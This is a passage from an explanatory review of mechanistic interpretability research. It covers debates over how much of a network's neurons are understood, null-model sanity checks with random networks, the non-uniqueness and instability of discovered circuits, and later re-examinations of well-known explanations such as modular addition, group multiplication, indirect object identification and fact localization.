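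Arora, Wu and colleagues had already shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer's computation with a few active features. Many of those features were copies of single neurons. The rest varied between training runs, which suggests that some reflect the transcoder more than the model. But they also represented many more interpretable concepts, so a catalogue of neurons may leave out concepts that depend on several neurons together.

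### The objections

Hilton complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Media Monitor* attributes to him an estimate of less than 0.01% for top-tier models, without any calculation behind it. The estimate is best read as an expert's judgement of scale. It fits ARC's aim of predicting what a network will do from its mechanism, since a researcher could name every neuron in a model and still be unable to predict its behaviour.

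Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda has reasons to set a high standard. He co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why his team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering, and in the 2023 debate he agreed that ruling out deception by listing a model's features would take about 99.9% coverage. Even the 96–98% of poles that Cammarata considers at least partly understood would fall short of that.

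Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. He argued in 2025 that neural networks should be much easier to understand than brains, so he isn't a sceptic about interpretability in general. "Hunch" was a fair description of the language-model estimates in October, when they rested on preliminary audits, but it is less fair now that Goodfire has published its tests. His second objection is harder to answer. Jonas and Kording studied a chip in which every transistor had a simple and fully known role, and their methods still didn't reveal how the chip worked.

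Cammarata has conceded that some people take his claims too far, that the news isn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is one of several papers that now study groups of neurons instead of single ones.

A replication by the pseudonymous team inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raised a different objection. The team noted that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model, and tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

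In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The number also rose in the other families, though sometimes by much less.

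| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At one second per neuron label, a person would need about four hours to read the labels for a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 79 hours in the largest. AI agents can read faster, and many of those neurons probably contribute very little. But an explanation made up of 286,000 neurons is still long, even if each neuron is easy to understand on its own.

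The team also found that Goodfire's 7.8% would be higher if it covered the whole model. Once they counted the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

They also reported that in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective because the router had already sorted the tokens. For example, an expert that receives mostly legal text will have neurons that seem to specialise in law. When the team sorted the same tokens with a simple grouping method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

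The replication measures how many neurons a model needs. Despite its title, it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90% estimate, because a model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear function. The team plans to test the estimate in a separate labelling study.

### What each figure counts

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 project | 1.7% | neurons interpretable by its most generous measure |
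| Cammarata | about 90% | neuron poles with one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | 95% | correct predictions of whether a neuron fires in a passage |
| Shone and Dunlap | about 1% or less | cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once |
| Lindsey and colleagues | about 25% | prompts whose circuit graph gave satisfying insight |
| Hilton, in *Media Monitor* | under 0.01% | the inner workings of leading models |

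*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* points out that descriptions of neurons, features, circuits and whole populations of neurons are compatible. They describe the same computation at different scales, so an estimate of how much is understood can be high at one scale and very low at another.

Suppose 90% of a network's neurons have correct descriptions, and each answer depends on 88 of them. If the missing descriptions are scattered at random, the chance that all 88 neurons behind an answer have correct ones is:

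0.9<sup>88</sup> ≈ 0.00009, or 0.009%

One researcher could truthfully report that she understands 90% of the neurons, and another that fewer than 0.01% of the answers have a complete explanation. Hilton may have reached his figure another way. Requiring an explanation to cover all 88 neurons is also too strict for most purposes, because one that lacks a minor neuron can still be useful.

Understanding every neuron would not mean understanding the whole language model. Goodfire's neurons all belong to one type of layer, and the model also relies on attention. A list of what each neuron does wouldn't explain how they work together either. Someone could know that one neuron stands for Texas and another for capital cities without knowing how the model combines them to get "Austin".

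Google DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from earlier networks and found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important than the confusing ones. If the same holds for Qwen3-32B, the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands are, on average, about as important as the rest.

### How large is a 2.9% rise in loss?

Goodfire calls the effect of removing 92.2% of the activations modest. Whether the effect is modest depends on how hard it would be to regain the lost performance. One way to express this is effective compute, the amount of training compute that would produce an equally bad model. No published scaling curve is available to make this conversion for Goodfire's model, but the invented curve used earlier shows how much the conversion matters.

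On that curve, the loss starts at 2.0, of which more compute could remove only 0.3. The exponent, which sets how fast that 0.3 shrinks as compute grows, is 0.05. A rise of 2.9% adds 0.058, so the reducible part grows from 0.3 to 0.358. The drop in compute that would have the same effect is:

(0.358 ÷ 0.3)<sup>1/0.05</sup> ≈ 34

On this curve, the reduced model performs like one trained with about 1/34 of the compute. If the exponent were 0.15 instead of 0.05, it would perform like one trained with about a third of the compute. The same 2.9% could therefore be a moderate or a severe loss of ability.

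Theloss in compute also depends on how much reducible loss the model has left. A better model on the first curve might have a loss of 1.9, of which only 0.2 is reducible. For that model, a 2.9% rise in loss would equal about 130 times less compute. So if larger models are closer to the lowest achievable loss, a fixed limit of 2.9% lets them lose more ability than smaller ones. Larger models would then need even more neurons than the replication found to keep the same share of their effective compute.

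On the first curve, an explanation that raised the loss by about 9% would match a model trained with 0.01% of the compute. From this same experiment, supporters of the explanation could say that it preserves nearly all of the model's performance, and critics could say that it captures 0.01% of what went into the model.

### What would remain in dispute?

Suppose all sides replaced every neuron's activation with the value predicted from its written description, then reported the effective compute of the resulting model. Much of the difference between 90% and 0.01% would disappear, because nobody would be counting labels any more. The researchers might still expect very different scores, but that would be a factual disagreement the experiment could settle. Cammarata's view implies that most of what a neuron does has a short description, so better descriptions should steadily raise the score.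 If combinations of neurons do much of the computation, the score would stop rising while most of the model's ability was still missing.

They would also disagree about what a good score would make possible. testingthewaters recalls that researchers originally wanted interpretability to explain unexpected behaviour, and perhaps to anticipate it in models not yet built. Goodfire's descriptions come from experiments on existing models and text. The descriptions might predict ordinary firings very well and still fail on an unfamiliar prompt, where a dangerous behaviour is most likely to have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear how well the methods carry over to companies' unpublished designs, though testingthewaters thinks it reasonable to expect that some of the work will.

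Finally, the score wouldn't determine how much understanding is enough. A good description of a few neurons may already be enough for someone who wants to steer a model or find one planted behaviour. Someone who wants to rule out deception needs good descriptions of nearly all the neurons and needs to know how they combine. Cammarata's essay gives more reason for optimism about the first two goals than about ruling out deception.

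## How often do interpretability methods find explanations that are not there?

An estimate of how much researchers understand about a network is only useful if the explanations behind it describe something the network learned. To check this, researchers can repeat the dead salmon test on a null model, a network with random weights that has learned nothing, and see whether they still get an explanation. On several common measures, explanations of random networks score about as well as explanations of trained ones. Nobody has measured what share of published explanations are false, and the share probably differs a lot between methods.

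*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small demonstration using BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, reduced each layer's activations to a list of main patterns, and tested whether each pattern was correlated with how positive the review was. Some were, at a threshold that allows one false positive in 20 tests on average. The experimenters deliberately left out the usual correction for multiple tests, and applying it would remove these results. But the missing correction doesn't explain why a simple classifier trained on the random activations also judged new sentences better than chance.

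The paper separates four problems that are easy to confuse. Estimation error means a result depends on accidents of the data or settings, like the false alarms above. Misspecification means even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a list of keywords would for a neuron that detects sarcasm. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth problem is that researchers may claim something different from what they measured. For example, they may show that they can read a review's tone from the activations, but report that the network works out the tone.

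### Heatmaps and probes

Saliency maps, or heatmaps, were an early case. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible when the network's weights are randomised. A map that looks the same with trained and random weights can't show what the network learned, and may just trace the outlines in the picture.

Other methods pass this test. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a method that scores how much each part of a bird or aircraft contributed to a network's answer. When the experimenters randomised the weights that represent each class, the network's accuracy on birds fell from 92% to 1.5%, and the new ranking of parts was uncorrelated with the old one. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compared heatmaps from a trained weather model with heatmaps from five random versions. The random versions' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the trained model's. These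 methods respond to what the network learned, but their explanations could still be wrong. A method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, since different weights would give different patterns.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's activations. The film-review classifier was one. In a larger test, the experimenters behind *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 random copies, then calculated:

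p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (number of random networks + 1)

If none of the 100 random networks matches the real one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is still below the usual 5% threshold.

On film reviews, probes on every layer of the real BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "dull" different lists of numbers, and a probe trained on enough labelled reviews can itself learn which lists go with praise.

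When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160M. This time the experimenters kept the model's learned embeddings (the numbers it assigns to each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. So the layers had learned some geography, but if the experimenters had compared the results only with guessing, they would have credited the layers with information the embeddings already contained.

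The choice of null model matters a great deal. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in the activations of networks that solve equations from physics. A common check is to shuffle a concept's values across points in space and see whether its correlation with the activations disappears. Every concept passed easily, because the concepts vary smoothly in space and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Untrained networks also compute smooth functions, so *PhysSAE* used them as null models, along with networks trained on other equations.

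### Sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the feature, then used that description to recognise tokens that activate it. The recognition scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped.

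Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a token got fresh random numbers every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the features in the random networks come from the text. If a random network treats "Tuesday" the same way each time, an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday", and that description is correct. They accept that the autoencoders may be faithfully interpreting a random network's simple computation. But presenting such a feature as something the network learned would be a mistake.

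The scores did not capture one difference between the features of trained and random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts, whereas most features in random models stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

Trained networks sometimes score higher than random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference for a one-layer model, Heap and colleagues found one for their smallest models, and another team found that autoencoders extract much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones. But among the Pythia models the difference shrank as the models grew, which suggests that these scores may be less useful for large models.

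In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted when features were active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak.

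However, the most successful of these autoencoders were only partly random. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and it could move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A direction within that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves room for a lot of learning. Autoencoders with completely fixed random parts did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained one, and scoring at most 0.63 on editing facts.

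Some of the benchmarks are also unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran them on autoencoders for the same layer of the same language model. When a benchmark detects concepts with a single feature, differences below 0.035 between two runs can be noise, so scores of 0.69 and 0.72 may not reflect a real difference. Two other benchmarks gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is best. With such benchmarks, a tie between trained and random autoencoders may be due to flaws in the benchmark rather than in the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as an argument against using them.

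Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew the right answer. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, a few common and most rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. The artificial features were simpler than real ones in that each was active independently of the others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, the kind that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4, recovered 43%.

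### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal tests should be less likely to support false explanations because they change the network instead of only reading from it. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to part of the network's activations, and swaps those activations between inputs. For example, a model might be told that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, then asked who received it. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Kristi was named second, so the algorithm answers "Juana". If the researcher swaps in the matching activations from a sentence where the giver was named first, the model should answer "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

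Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Passing this test is then no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for any given output, each layer has some setting that produces it. A complicated enough pairing can work out the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do with it, and choose activations that produce that answer, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the pairing performs.

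In the experiments, this happened even in networks that couldn't do the task. Using a small neural network as the pairing gave perfect scores on the gift-giving task for Pythia models with random weights, including sizes that don't learn the task even after full training.

The proof shows that a perfect pairing exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. On a simpler task, one of the three algorithms tested never scored much above 50%, probably because the pairing wasn't powerful enough.

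The test became informative again when Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear pairings, which can rotate the activations but not transform them in more complicated ways. Scores then came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. The test therefore works if networks store concepts linearly, but there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Linear pairings could miss those concepts, and researchers who allow more complicated pairings to catch them may find mechanisms that aren't there.

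### Many explanations for one behaviour

Comparing a network with random ones can correct for chance, for structure already in the input, and for methods that fit almost anything, but it can also overcorrect. For example, the words themselves carry much of the information about parts of speech, and BERT may well use it. If so, a researcher who counted only BERT's advantage over random networks would underestimate what BERT represents. If two rival explanations both outperform a null model, comparing them with it also doesn't show which is right.

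Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. These circuits had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of what their neurons do, for a total of 45,543.

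For another network of the same size, they list 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Two of them disagree about the last step. If P and Q are the two neurons just before the output, both interpretations describe their activations like this:

| Inputs | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output neuron could be reversing P and ignoring Q, or copying Q and ignoring P. Both interpretations fit every row. A researcher could test them by changing P alone, which should flip the output if the first is right and leave it unchanged if the second is.

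The total of 45,543 comes from a looser test, which checks only whether each neuron's activations fit its proposed role. Interventions like this one would probably eliminate many of those interpretations. But Méloux and colleagues also ran a causal test of two algorithms on the first network, using swaps like those in causal abstraction, and found 159 competing ways to place the algorithms in the network that passed every swap.

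Some rival explanations are little more than rewordings of each other. In the second network, one algorithm computes "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another computes "neither both nor none" and fits the same neurons with the opposite labels. Other rival explanations put the same step in different neurons, so they differ in substance about where the computation happens.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, so these counts may not carry over to language models, which perform many tasks. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

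*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for the same problem in real language models from three families. For each question, it tested every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would report as the explanation. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always settle which one is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does an equally simple one containing only B. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the B-only explanation. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, leaving only the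 explanation that includes both neurons. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding them in a large network is an unsolved problem.

### How much do circuits change with data and settings?

Even when a correct circuit exists, researchers may find a different one each time they search. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (first released in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used a popular family of methods that estimates how much each connection matters and keeps the most important ones. They compared two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one.

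They first repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same examples. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. The overlap was higher, about 0.8, with newly generated or paraphrased prompts.

Changing the settings made a much bigger difference. In one task, the model must complete a sentence with a later year than the one already mentioned. The experimenters first found a circuit of 28 connections. When they changed how they averaged the scores and what they replaced activations with, they found a circuit of ten connections, only three of which were in the first circuit. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of prompts, so neither was clearly better.

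The gift-giving task had an even lower overlap, with circuits of six and nine connections that shared just one. This is weaker evidence, because both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, and bad explanations would be expected to differ. But bad explanations can also be fairly similar, as they were when the task was to match a verb to its subject. Different settings gave circuits with overlaps above 0.5, but these circuits disagreed with the model about three quarters of the time.

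Part of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues calculated each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was still about half the average effect. With the faster approximations that researchers normally use, it was larger than the average. Méloux and colleagues point out that unstable circuits don't prove non-identifiability, since more data or better approximations might reduce the variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to find circuits that are guaranteed to stay stable when the examples change.

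### Can several explanations all be useful?

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that it doesn't matter how many explanations fit, as long as they help people predict and control the network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and give identical predictions. They can use either one without deciding which is true.

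This is a good defence of explanations that agree about every intervention someone might want to make, but it doesn't cover P and Q. Someone who wanted to change the network's answers would edit P if they believed one interpretation and Q if they believed the other, and at least one of those edits might not work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this on circuits produced by different combinations of seven reasonable analysis choices, and found that the circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

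Explanations that name different parts of a network may still describe the same algorithm. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms in circuits stay fairly consistent across training and model size even when different parts carry them out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an earlier finding that, in GPT-2 Medium, gift-giving sentences and questions about coloured objects share about 78% of their important attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens). The model may therefore reuse one general procedure that detects a repeated item, suppresses it and copies the other.

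Circuits for different tasks can share parts simply because those parts matter for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, while circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but varied across examples. To show that two tasks share an algorithm, researchers would have to predict how changing a shared attention head affects both.

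## What happened when accepted explanations were checked again?

Researchers have re-examined several of the best-known explanations in interpretability, sometimes on the same trained networks the original papers described. Most were partly right. The usual mistake was to overstate how complete an explanation was or the range of networks it applied to.

### Modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, the fixed number is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do modular addition with 113, and reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm the networks learned.

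The algorithm treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which makes 10 into (0.5, −0.866) and 3 into (0, 1). It then applies the school formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(300° + 90°) = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. To choose its output, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

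score = 0.866 × cos(30° × c) + 0.5 × sin(30° × c)

The score is 1 for c = 1, 0.866 for c = 2, and −1 for c = 7, which is on the opposite side of the clock.

With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 3° apart and would get almost the same score. The network in the paper avoids this by using five circles, on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the number next to it scores about −2.

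Nanda and colleagues had unusually good evidence for their explanation. Their formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some very similar networks use a different algorithm. They called the earlier algorithm the Clock. When they fixed a network's attention to weight both numbers equally, the network learned an algorithm they called the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The points for 10 and 3 average to (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15°. The network then doubles this angle to get 30°.

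The two algorithms can be told apart by how they score sums of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The Pizza averages the two numbers' positions, which works badly for these sums because the average lies near the centre. Its score for the right answer to 10 + 3 is only 0.26, compared with 0.97 for the same answer to 7 + 6. The Clock's score is 1 in both cases. For 10 + 4, the Pizza's average is exactly at the centre, so every answer scores zero and a network needs more circles to break the tie.

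When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a good fit with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues agreed that the Clock explanation was right for their example network with ordinary attention. But only 34% of the one-layer networks they trained, and 6–12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The others need a different explanation, which the researchers left for later work.

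Both papers had also left a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that researchers had described what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. It found that each neuron in a Pizza network in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that together the rectangles approximate an integral that gives the doubled angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues could then put a limit on the layer's error without running every possible input. Nanda and colleagues had "fully" explained their network in January 2023, but their explanation had the same kind of gap, and it took nearly two years for anyone to fill it even for the simpler Pizza networks.

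Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and argued that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They grouped the neurons by frequency and found that in both networks each group's inputs form a flat disc, as expected for the Pizza algorithm, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variation. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a single abstract algorithm for both kinds of network.

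Whether the two kinds of network count as the same depends on the level of detail. The proof in the 2025 re-examination assumes that every neuron adds a wave for the first number to a wave for the second, but the paper's appendix reports that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond to the sum directly. The two kinds of network also still differ strongly on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the two inputs affect the output. No check so far has overturned the findings about the circles, the small set of frequencies or the scores that peak at the right answer, and the remaining dispute is about how the networks get from the circles to the scores.

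Researchers had been too pessimistic about networks that learned modular multiplication. These networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they gave this impression because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of the same base. With remainders after dividing by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Once the researchers reordered the numbers by their exponents, they found that the network used only a few frequencies and was about as readable as the ones that add.

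### The arithmetic of groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. They reported that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and get the answer from the product. The Clock is a special case of this method, because a matrix can represent a rotation.

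They had the same kind of evidence as for modular addition. Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores, and using those patterns alone cut the loss by 70%. Removing the directions that were supposed to hold the main matrix product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. On their account, many neurons check where one object ends up. Suppose a neuron checks whether object 1 ends up in place 5, and the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the value of the place where the first shuffle puts object 1, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second shuffle fills place 5. If these are the same place, the values cancel and object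 1 ends up in place 5. Twenty-five such checks are enough to identify any shuffle, and none involves multiplying matrices.

Most of the original evidence fits both accounts. Removing the important neurons ruins the network whichever algorithm those neurons carry out. Stander and colleagues also proved that a network that counts matching positions produces output scores that correlate with the patterns the matrix theory predicts. They couldn't replicate the rest. Apart from the simplest case, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, they found no matrices in the weights and no sign of matrix multiplication.

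They then tested a prediction that follows from their own account but not from the matrix account. These neurons replace negative sums with zero, so a single neuron can't distinguish a match from a mismatch that produces a negative sum. If the neurons check for matches, they should do it better when they output the sum's absolute value instead. The experimenters made that change without retraining, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

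In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed, including Stander and colleagues, who wrote that they had completely reverse-engineered the networks. The network learns a fixed set of points, and the matrices move these points onto one another, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners. This partly reconciles the two accounts, because the matrices matter but the network uses them through their effect on a few points.

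Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a proof. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network, and the program ran three times faster than trying every input. For 45% of the networks trained on five objects, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55%, the explanation may be wrong or incomplete, or it may be right but the proof too crude to show it.

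The matrix account is still in use. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends it to multiplication problems that don't form a group.

### Who received the drink?

The gift-giving task that several researchers used to test circuits is technically called indirect object identification. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a Redwood Research study. For prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues explained GPT-2 small's answer with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. The most important groups suppress the repeated name and copy the other one to the output.

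This was the largest explanation of its kind for a language model at the time. Wang and colleagues supported it with experiments that changed activations inside the model. They also checked whether the circuit performed like the whole model, left out anything important, or included anything unnecessary. They reported that these checks supported the explanation but pointed to gaps in it.

The best-known result is that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives the definition of this measure. For each prompt, researchers subtract the wrong name's score from the right name's score. They average this difference over all prompts, for the model and for the circuit, and compare the two averages. As with causal scrubbing, errors in opposite directions can cancel out and give a bad explanation a perfect score.

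The figure also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor choices, such as whether to remove whole components or the connections between them, could change such scores considerably. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a circuit can score well by matching the model's outputs while researchers interfere with the other parts, but still behave worse on new prompts than a lower-scoring circuit of the same size.

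In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small chose the right name on this task 79.7% of the time. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore disagree with the model on about a fifth of the prompts and could not explain any of the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits account for the model's errors as well as its successes.

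Circuits for this task may also apply only to a narrow range of sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used automatic methods to find circuits in GPT-2 on one type of sentence, then tested them on others. A score of 1 normally means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. With one method, a circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. These circuits were found automatically and contained only 5% of the model's connections, so the low scores are stronger evidence about automatic search than about the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand.

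Nobody has overturned the basic account of what the heads do, and researchers still use it as a reference when they test new methods. But later work has shown that the 87% figure is less informative than it seems about how closely the circuit follows the model.

### Where does a model keep a fact?

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that language models store facts in particular middle layers. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled the activations for "The Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring them in certain middle layers at the last token of the name often brought the answer back. Rewriting weights in one of those layers could also change the model's answer, for instance making it say that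 the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The results from restoring activations and editing weights seemed to confirm each other.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that connection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, editing the layer it identifies should work best. They found almost no relationship between tracing results and editing success. Edits often worked just as well in other layers, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did.

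Both original observations still hold. Restoring those activations brings back the answer, and edits there change it. The mistake was to treat a successful edit as evidence of where the fact was stored. An edit can change the answer by altering a step in the computation that produces it, even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

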